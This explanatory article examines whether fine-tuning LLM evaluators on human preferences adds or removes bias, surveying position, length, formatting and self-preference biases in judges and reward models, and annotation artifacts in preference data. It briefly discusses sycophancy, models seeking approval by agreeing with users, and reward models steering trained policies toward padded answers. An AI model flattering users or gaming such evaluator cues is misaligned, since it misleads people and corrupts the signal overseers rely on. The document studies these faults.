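# Does fine-tuning evaluators on human preferences add bias or remove it?

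## Two kinds of evaluator and what counts as bias

Large language models write far more answers to open-ended questions than people can grade, so developers leave much of the grading to other language models, called evaluators. An evaluator either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. Developers use these judgments to rank models on public leaderboards and, in many training pipelines, to determine what the next model learns.

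Developers can give a general-purpose model a prompt that explains how to grade, which makes it a generalist judge, or they can fine-tune a model to produce a fine-tuned evaluator. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, in this case so that its verdicts match the choices people made between pairs of answers. Both kinds of evaluator show systematic faults, such as a tendency to favour the longer answer. Fine-tuning might reduce these faults because the model learns from actual human choices, whereas a prompt can only describe the standard they supply. It might also add to the faults, because people have biases of their own and the training passes them on.

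### One question through three evaluators

Suppose a user asks how long to hard-boil an egg. Answer A is ten minutes in boiling water, then cold water. Answer B contains the same instructions within two paragraphs of general remarks about kitchen timing.

A generalist judge receives one text containing grading instructions, the question and both answers. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the procedure as joining an input to a context and letting the model generate an evaluation from the two, word by word. The model's weights (the numbers learned in training) do not change. A well-known template, which Lambert reprints in full in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. It instructs the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of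 detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The model then writes a short explanation and ends with a letter indicating A, B or a tie. Other templates ask for a score from 1 to 10, or for a yes or no. *RightDiff* (2026), which presents a method for training evaluators, describes such judges as working "without any task-specific training".

Fine-tuned evaluators come in two forms. One is the generative judge, which reads much the same text as the generalist and also writes out its verdict, often after a rationale. Its output for the two egg answers may look identical to the generalist's, but its weights are different. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual recipe. Developers collect questions, answers and recorded evaluations, choose a template such as "pick the better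 of two", and train the model to reproduce the recorded evaluation when given the rest. Newer recipes go beyond imitation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a shift from prompting to supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected outputs, and more recently to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

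A reward model outputs a score instead of text. Developers attach a small linear layer that converts a language model's final internal state into this score, which is a single number. The reward model scores each answer to a question in a separate pass. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 2.0, B wins. Since the model never processes the two answers together, their order cannot affect the result, whereas it can affect a judge that reads both at once. Other reward models score single words or reasoning steps and learn from labels of correctness.

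The names vary from paper to paper. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of evaluators on legal questions, divides them into the same three families but calls all three reward models and labels the family that produces numbers "discriminative".

To set the scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score, the assumption becomes:

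P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the question, r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that question, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. The egg answers differ by 0.8 in B's favour, so the probability that an annotator would prefer B is 69%. Lambert points out that only the difference matters. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The 69% is also a measure of confidence, and its calibration (whether answers given 69% win 69% of the time) is a separate question from which answer scores higher.

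Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

"Chosen" is the answer the annotator picked and "rejected" is the other one. If the annotator picked B, the loss on the egg pair is 0.37. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 1.17, and training corrects the two scores more than twice as strongly because the model had scored B higher. The formula has no term for accuracy or helpfulness, so the annotator's choice affects the loss in the same way whether it was based on sound advice or a pleasing length.

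These details matter most when the evaluator supplies a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy (the model under training) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A leaderboard judge that favours long answers misranks some systems, but a reward model that does so pushes the policy towards long answers whether or not the extra length helps anyone. Generalist judges can also influence training, because developers can use their verdicts in place of human labels when building preference data. Price is a large part of the reason. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at about a dollar or more in 2026, and that of a label from a model at less than a cent.

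### Bias, error and noise

An evaluator can return a wrong verdict without being biased. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes judgment bias from judgment error. An ideal judge's verdict depends only on the qualities of each answer that are relevant to the task. An actual judge's verdict may also depend on irrelevant attributes, such as tone or formatting, and on the context, such as the order of the answers or a remark about what most people think. Judgment bias is a systematic change in the verdict when these irrelevant factors vary and the relevant qualities stay fixed. A judgment error is a wrong estimate of the relevant qualities, caused by lack of knowledge or faulty reasoning.

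Their example of an error concerns the square root of 36. One answer gives 6. The other, which has much the same style and length, gives 7, claiming that 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that picks the second answer has missed the false multiplication, and that mistake is enough to explain the choice without any irrelevant feature.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate bias with the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. One answer correctly says 0.9. The other says 0.11 and attributes the claim to a reference work called *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. A judge has an authority bias if it chooses correctly without the citation but changes its verdict when the citation appears. To detect this bias, a researcher needs a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. Zhou and colleagues then measure the share of originally correct verdicts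 that become wrong once they add a cue such as the citation. They call this share the bias sensitivity rate.

Error and bias are harder to separate in practice than by definition. A judge that understands decimals well should be hard to sway with an invented citation, so a cue probably has the most effect where the judge's estimate of quality is weakest. Errors and biases are therefore likely to occur on the same questions, even though fixing an error requires better knowledge and fixing a bias requires making the judge insensitive to the cue.

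By this definition, a preference for long answers is also not always a bias. If the question calls for a full explanation, the longer answer may be better because it contains more of what the user needs. Length is an irrelevant attribute only when the extra words add nothing, as in answer B about the egg.

Noise is variation without a consistent direction. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the same pairs of answers ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature, which controls randomness in generation, set to zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from real users, the verdicts still flipped at a rate of 4.9% per comparison. Among comparisons where the verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%. Other judges' overall rates ranged from 0.13% to nearly 10%. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, but the suspected causes are small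 rounding differences and the way cloud servers batch requests together.

Repetition removes most of this noise. In the same experiment, the same models filled the top places in all ten runs, however many top places Ayyagari considered. But bias remains when a judge is run repeatedly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 generalist judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that agreed with themselves almost perfectly across runs (a coefficient above 0.95) but were strongly biased by position. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far one slot's share of wins was from the 0.5 expected of an unbiased judge. For Qwen 3 8B the difference was 0.192, so one slot won about 69% of the time.

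*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) identifies the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge as sources of uncertainty, in addition to the variation within one judge. At temperature 1, a judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with one another only 76% of the time. A result for one generalist judge under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about generalist judges as a class.

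### Biased compared with what

A claim that a verdict is biased needs to specify a reference point from which the verdict deviates. For position, the reference point is obvious, because swapping the order of two answers should not change the verdict. For length, tone or confidence, it could be either the quality the evaluator is meant to measure or the preferences of the annotators whose choices make up the training data.

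Researchers measure bias against both human preferences and task-related quality, sometimes within one paper. Zhou and colleagues introduce judgment biases as departures from human preferences, then define them formally against task-related quality. Their test treats human labels as correct and, for most types of bias, uses a second model to check that the labels still hold after the researchers have edited the answers. The choice of reference can matter a good deal. Norman and colleagues compared their judges with expert human preferences on MT-Bench and with objective correctness on JudgeBench. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The two tests also use different questions, so the change of reference may not explain the whole drop.

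A line of bookkeeping keeps the two references apart. It is plain arithmetic and not a published result:

evaluator − quality = (annotators − quality) + (evaluator − annotators)

Label bias is the gap between annotators' judgments and actual quality, and evaluator deviation is the gap between the evaluator's judgments and the annotators'. We can measure both by how often the longer of two equally good answers wins. An ideal grader would pick the longer one half the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that annotators pick it 60% of the time, a generalist judge 75% and a fine-tuned evaluator 65%.

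| | Longer answer wins | Label bias (points) | Evaluator deviation (points) | Distance from quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 60% | +10 | none | +10 |
| Generalist judge | 75% | +10 | +15 | +25 |
| Fine-tuned evaluator | 65% | +10 | +5 | +15 |

In this example, fine-tuning has removed 10 of the 15 points of deviation and none of the label bias. More labels of the same kind might bring the evaluator from 65% down to 60%, but they would not push it lower, because at 60% it matches its annotators exactly.

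Whether fine-tuning helps therefore depends on the judge's starting point. If the generalist judge had picked the longer answer 52% of the time, the same successful training would have moved it to around 60% and widened its gap from the rate based on quality from 2 points to 10. Measured only by agreement with the annotators, the judge would have improved.

The two terms can also cancel. If a generalist judge picks the longer answer exactly half the time, the label bias of +10 and the judge's deviation of −10 sum to zero. The judge is then unbiased relative to quality, but it seems to undervalue length when compared with the annotators' choices, and it would score lower on a benchmark made from those choices. This cancellation applies to one cue on one set of questions, so the judge may still be swayed by confident phrasing.

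To measure label bias, a researcher needs a standard of quality that does not come from the annotators. Arithmetic and factual questions provide one. For a poem or a piece of personal advice, the only standard may be what people prefer, and then whether a preference counts as label bias or legitimate taste depends on what one thinks the evaluator is for.

### Two facts that blur the comparison

Generalist judges have usually already had preference training as assistants. Anthropic lists human feedback among the techniques used to train Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, along with Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers against written principles. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, also underwent "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant. Some of the 15 points of deviation in the invented example could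 therefore come from annotators who compared chatbot answers before anyone used the model to grade. Lambert writes that the leading models are also trained extensively for judging, because laboratories and their customers depend on it. If so, "no training specific to judging" describes what the user of a generalist judge did, but may be false of the model's full history. Even a careful experiment that fine-tunes a copy of an assistant for grading and compares it with the original measures the effect of further preference training on a model that has already had some.

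The other complication is that many fine-tuned judges learned from the verdicts of another model. Huang, Qu and colleagues examined four open judges and list human annotation for only one, Auto-J. JudgeLM and Prometheus learned from annotations by OpenAI's GPT-4, and PandaLM from annotations by GPT-3.5. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from models has low noise and high bias. This is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, but it suggests that the source of the labels could matter as much as the fine-tuning itself. If the invented generalist judge, at 75%, labelled the training data, a new evaluator could copy it perfectly, show no deviation from its training labels, and still be 25 points away from quality. If JudgeLM or Prometheus leans further towards some cue than GPT-4 does, that is evidence about learning from a model's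 verdicts, but it doesn't show what training on human preferences would have done.

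## Biases of generalist judges used without further training

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023, identified the main biases of prompted judges in the same work. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), they found that the judges had high agreement with people but favoured answers in one position, longer answers and their own answers. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the list to twelve biases and used a language model to create counterfactual pairs automatically, for instance by padding an answer. Newer models have replaced the judges in those experiments. Measurements from 2026 disagree about the size of each bias, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each experiment holds fixed.

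### Position

A prompted judge reads both answers at once, so their order can affect its verdict. Order seems to matter most when the judge has little else to distinguish the answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which position bias was strongest between answers of similar quality. Norman and colleagues' results fit that pattern. Among 16 of their judges, swapping the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. But two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

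Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, counted how often judges chose the same position both before and after the two answers were swapped. Their benchmark has 2,205 answer pairs in seven languages, and people recorded a preference or a tie for each pair on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. Across twelve generalist judges, the first position won in both orders in 15.0% of decisions and the second position in 4.2%. The most biased judge was Qwen2.5-7B, with 45.7% for the first position and 3.5% for the second.

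A judge can have only a small average preference for one slot and still change many verdicts when the responses are swapped. Qwen3-32B favoured the first slot in 4.9% of decisions and the second in 5.7%, but it kept its verdict after the swap only 68.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 had an equally small net preference and kept 87.4% of its verdicts.

The direction of the bias can also change between tasks for the same model. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the first slot in PRIMEAPE, and in *The Coin Flip Judge?* the first answer won a majority of its repeated verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, it leaned towards the second slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 329 comparisons there in which order appeared to bias GPT-4o-mini, and in 273 of them it chose the second slot in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such comparisons and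 chose the first slot in both orders once. A developer who measured GPT-4o-mini's bias on chat answers and subtracted a fixed amount from the first slot's score would have made its verdicts on summaries worse.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) swapped the order of real answers and recorded a tie wherever the two verdicts disagreed. GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21% of its verdicts, so order affected many of its decisions. The paper nevertheless reports that position bias is now negligible, based on a test in which five judges from 2024 and 2025 compared two copies of the same answer. The gap between first-slot and second-slot choices was at most 4 percentage points, but a judge can easily see that two identical texts are tied.

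### Length and formatting

A preference for long answers may start as a reasonable inference, since longer answers usually contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that split an answer's win rate into a part that depends on length, through the amount of information in the answer, and a part that doesn't. Most of the advantage of long answers came from the amount of information.

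To isolate a preference for length itself, Soumik had a model expand 50 short answers without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The longer versions averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64. He computed the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. He did the same for 50 pairs with identical content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type, showing each pair in both orders.

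| Judge | Longer minus shorter | Longer minus shorter, reasoning first | Markdown minus prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

With a plain prompt, the Meta and Google models preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter. This difference in direction rests on little data. A score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net difference of six verdicts, and the score changed sign when the prompt asked for reasoning first. In 16 of the pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, but they don't test a preference for padding. On 25 other pairs, each pairing a complete answer with a version cut to about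 40% of its length, every judge picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those that preferred padding could recognise a truncated answer.

Another way to measure length bias is to compare judges with people on the same natural answers. In PRIMEAPE, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges chose it more often than the annotators did, and GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap, at 11.3 points. For overall quality, there was no gap when the answers' lengths differed by less than a quarter, but the gap reached 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

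Pairs that people called ties give a more direct test of length bias, because the annotator saw no difference in quality. When the judge picked a winner in these pairs, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, compared with about half the time for a judge unaffected by length. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. One annotator labelled each pair and a colleague reviewed it, so some ties may be mistakes, and the longer answers may have contained something the annotator missed.

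PRIMEAPE measures how far judges deviate from human annotators, but not how biased the annotators' labels are. In English, the annotators picked the longer answer 53.9% of the time and the judges 61.4%. In Hindi, the annotators picked it 77.0% of the time and the judges 74.2%. The judges favoured longer answers more in Hindi than in English, yet in Hindi they appear slightly biased against length because the annotators favoured it even more.

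Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the verdict, with all 21 judges below 0.011, where 0 means no linear relation. They suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023, but warn that they tried only one prompt. Their measure also has no human baseline. If better answers tend to be longer, an accurate judge should show a positive correlation, so a value near zero does not establish that a judge treats length correctly. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.0011, yet it strongly preferred the longer answer in Soumik's pairs. In PRIMEAPE, it exceeded the human rate by 9.9 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so by 6.6 points despite leaning towards shorter answers in Soumik's pairs. A model's length preference evidently depends on the answers and the measure as well as on the model.

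Formatting produced the largest effects in Soumik's experiment, and they varied with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always preferred markdown for mathematical and factual questions but had no preference for creative writing. Part of this preference could be legitimate, since headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to use. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in each of 30 pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53% for GPT-4o. There were only two annotators, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, the upper end of the margin of error for their 57% is about 70%, well below the Gemini and Claude rates.

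### Preference for its own or familiar text

The leading explanation of self-preference starts from how language models write. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and tends to choose likely ones, so its own answers consist mostly of text that it rates as probable. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a given model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens))

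Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to each one. Perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of 1/4, and 2 if every token has a probability of 1/2. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) summarises work by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that judges favour low-perplexity answers in general, including their own. If so, a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them, and it should also favour answers from models that write similarly. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges do favour functionally similar models.

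Self-preference is hard to measure because some models do write better answers. A strong model that picks its own answer 80% of the time may have written the better answer 80% of the time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which concerns medical questions, avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer, so that the answer's quality cancels out. It takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. If outside judges place the answer third on average and its author places it first, the self-preference score is +2.

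The judges' differing competence does not cancel out. A model that gave a wrong answer may be unable to tell right from wrong on that question, and will then often vote for its own answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and recorded the probability that it voted for that answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful answer and recorded the probability again:

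self-preference = P(vote for own bad answer) − P(vote for another model's bad answer)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%. Subtracting the control reduced this to 0.3 points. For Qwen2.5 72B, the subtraction reduced the figure from 62.0% to 19.3 points. Across reproductions of four earlier experiments, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. The subtraction may also remove some real bias. If a judge favours familiar text from any source, and the substitute answer is about as familiar as its own, the subtraction cancels out that preference.

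Evidence of self-preference in newer judges is also mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores ten judges gave their own answers with the scores they gave others' answers. Without controls, GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences.

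PRIMEAPE found self-preference even after applying a different control. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much more a judge favoured a related model's answers than the human labels did, then subtracted the same measure for six unrelated judges. Nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. It was strongest on overall quality and naturalness and weakest on safety. Being in the same model family predicted self-preference poorly, since GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0. The control judges included two small models that often failed to return a usable verdict, so differences in competence could still account for part of the gap between related and unrelated judges.

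### Repeatable scores and shared errors

A developer can check a judge's consistency without human labels, but a consistent judge may still agree poorly with people. Tiwari (2026) tested this in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* with two small models that run on local hardware, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. The human annotators' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average.

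Llama also scored the answers an average of 23 points higher than people did, and its low correlation with human scores shows that it ranked them differently too. Length does not explain the low correlation, which only changed from 0.275 to 0.265 after controlling for it. These figures may not carry over to stronger judges, or to better answers than the ones tested, which all came from a model with just 124 million parameters.

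Agreement between different judges is not a much safer guide. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). When one of them was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. A majority vote of the five therefore did slightly worse than the best single judge.

### What prompting can and cannot repair

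The standard remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and to keep the verdict if both runs agree and otherwise declare a tie. When Soumik tested five judges on 400 MT-Bench pairs, this raised their agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. But it lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict improved most judges' accuracy on LLMBar.

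| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swapping | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |

The harm from swapping follows largely from the tie rule. Suppose a judge reverses its verdict on 20 of 100 pairs that all have a clear winner. Asked once, it would get about 10 of those 20 right. The rule turns all 20 into ties, which count as wrong. In the MT-Bench sample, people called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, so a tie was often the right verdict there. Swapping shows where a judge is uncertain but doesn't make it better at telling the answers apart. Whether a tie is better than a guess depends on what the developer will do with the verdict.

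Asking judges to reason first produced the largest gain in the table, 13 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and reduced that model's markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49. But it also moved four of the five judges further towards longer answers. GPT-4o moved the most, from neutral to +0.26. A prompt that combined reasoning, a scoring rubric and order swapping gave Soumik's best result on MT-Bench, 71.0% agreement for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it cut Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%.

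Other experiments found less benefit from reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues report that reasoning had an inconsistent effect on self-preference and often increased it in Qwen models. In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues asked judges for a written rationale before each verdict. When the judge assessed all five criteria in one call, six of the nine judges that reliably returned usable verdicts agreed less with people than they had without a rationale. Rationales for wrong verdicts mostly argued for the mistake and contained little sign of the error. Readers who saw only these rationales identified the judge's wrong verdict in 87% of cases and the correct one in 2%.

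### What fine-tuning starts from

These judges favoured certain positions, lengths, formats and authors without any training for the tests in question. If a fine-tuned evaluator prefers long answers, that alone does not show that fine-tuning on human labels caused the preference. To find out, a researcher has to test the same model before and after training.

Training on human labels would also change these judges' biases in different ways. PRIMEAPE's English annotators chose longer answers less often than the judges did, so learning to imitate them accurately would reduce the judges' preference for length, while imitating the Hindi annotators would slightly increase it. Training on labels like those of Soumik's two readers would shift Gemini 2.5 Pro's formatting preference strongly towards prose but barely change GPT-4o's.

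Even position bias can enter through the labels. Excluding ties, PRIMEAPE's annotators chose answer A in 58% to 64% of judgments on four of the five criteria, perhaps because of the order or because better models' answers were more often in that slot. In either case, an evaluator trained on those pairs in their original order could learn to favour the first slot. Shuffling the answers before training would remove that pattern, but not a preference for length or formatting, since those features move with the answer.

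## Human preference labels and the cues that sway annotators

A preference label records which answer an annotator chose, but not why. If the chosen answers often share some surface feature, an evaluator can learn to reward that feature even if it is unrelated to quality. Researchers had already found this problem in an older kind of labelled text, and their tests for it also work on preference data.

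### Guessing the label from half the input

The older data came from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a sentence (the premise) and wrote three others (the hypotheses): one definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely false. Because the label describes how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should not reveal it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

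The workers had used shortcuts to write the hypotheses. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the false hypothesis said that she was not taking money for them, and the possibly true one added that she was helping to provide for her family. Across the dataset, words such as "nobody" and "never" signalled a false hypothesis, and long hypotheses were often possibly true. The instructions may have contributed, because their sample answer described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of a true hypothesis.

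Gururangan and colleagues named these patterns annotation artifacts, meaning regularities that predict the label but are not what the label is supposed to record. An artifact does not make any single example wrong, since the sentence about the bamboo seller does contradict its premise. The fault is in the mix of examples, so deleting some of them may not help. If a developer removed every false hypothesis containing "no", the word would then predict the other two labels.

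Models that read both sentences also seemed to rely on the artifacts. The best of three scored 93.4% on the examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that artifacts also appear when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses.

### The answer-only test

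The equivalent test for preference data is to train a scorer on pairs of answers with the question removed. If it predicts the annotators' choices more than half the time, the answers alone contain information about which one was chosen. The Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent an evaluator from relying on this information. *RRM* (2024) gives the example of a dataset in which many chosen answers contain bold type. A reward model can lower its loss by picking the bold answer without making much use of the question. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits a reward into a part that depends on the answer alone and a part that depends on the question and answer together.

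Answers alone predict a good deal about which one people will prefer. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) predicted human choices from embeddings of the answers, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. Adding the question to the embeddings did not improve the predictions. In a related test, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed the question from a trained reward model's input when scoring step-by-step solutions. This generally changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution did.

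Above-chance accuracy without the prompt does not prove an artifact. In language inference, the hypothesis alone should carry no information about the label, but an answer can be judged partly on its own, since a garbled or self-contradictory reply is bad whatever the user asked. An answer can also show what the question was. Movva and colleagues suggest that a reply beginning "For a trip to Rome under $1000" contains the user's criteria, so a scorer could judge its relevance without seeing the request.

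In this test, high accuracy on half the input is also only a warning that an evaluator might be ignoring the rest. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes experiments with edited contexts, on which a model that sees only half the input fails by design. Models trained on the full input mostly succeeded, even though their training data contained artifacts.

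A dataset can contain trivial patterns even if a model that sees only part of each input does poorly on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built datasets with trivial patterns that appear only when both halves of the input are present, then found such patterns in SNLI. A hypothesis-only model given some simple patterns from the premise solved 15% of the examples that researchers had considered hard.

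### Agreement with the user

Agreement with the user is a cue that an answer-only test can easily miss, because the user's opinion usually appears in the question. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. Sycophancy is their term for a model's seeking approval in unwanted ways. They took 15,000 pairs from the part of the dataset about helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then fitted this model to the human choices:

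P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they do not differ. Each α is the weight of that feature, and the method keeps it near zero unless the data support a larger value. With these 23 numbers, the model predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

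No single feature had a large effect. With everything else equal, the strongest changed the probability that an answer was preferred by about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. The labels therefore favor both truthfulness and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong. Because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a mistake, the regression doesn't show how much of the effect is label bias. The regression also depends on GPT-4's assessment of each answer.

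Later evidence suggests that the preference for agreement varies with the annotators and the setting. Movva and colleagues compared the same features across five datasets and found that Reddit users favoured critical answers that stress harmful consequences, while annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, disfavoured them. This makes it unlikely that all human feedback rewards agreement equally, although criticising a plan is not quite the same as contradicting the person who proposed it.

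### Features found without a prepared list

Sharma and colleagues chose their 23 features in advance, so their analysis could not find unanticipated cues. Movva and colleagues instead learned features from the data. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilt each difference from about four of 32 learned features. A language model described each feature in words, based on pairs in which that feature was strong. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in word count.

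They applied the method to seven datasets, after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features recovered 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's advantage over guessing. The features also resembled the reasons people gave. In 5,000 pairs with written explanations, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

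| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes on a public chatbot comparison site) | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about values and contested topics) | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
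| Community Alignment | Optimistic, with no criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (votes on replies) | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

The datasets disagree about refusals. HH-RLHF annotators preferred answers that turned down unethical requests, while LMArena voters tended to vote against refusals, often choosing toxic content instead. Developers commonly mix datasets, and a reward model trained on both of these would receive contradictory labels for similar pairs.

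After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues found it more likely that the figure for sustainability reflected the topic's irrelevance to the questions than hostility to environmental concerns. Of the Community Alignment annotators, 75% described themselves as left-leaning or centrist. They were right to mark down an irrelevant digression, but an evaluator that learned to subtract points for the topic would do so even when a user asked how to reduce household waste.

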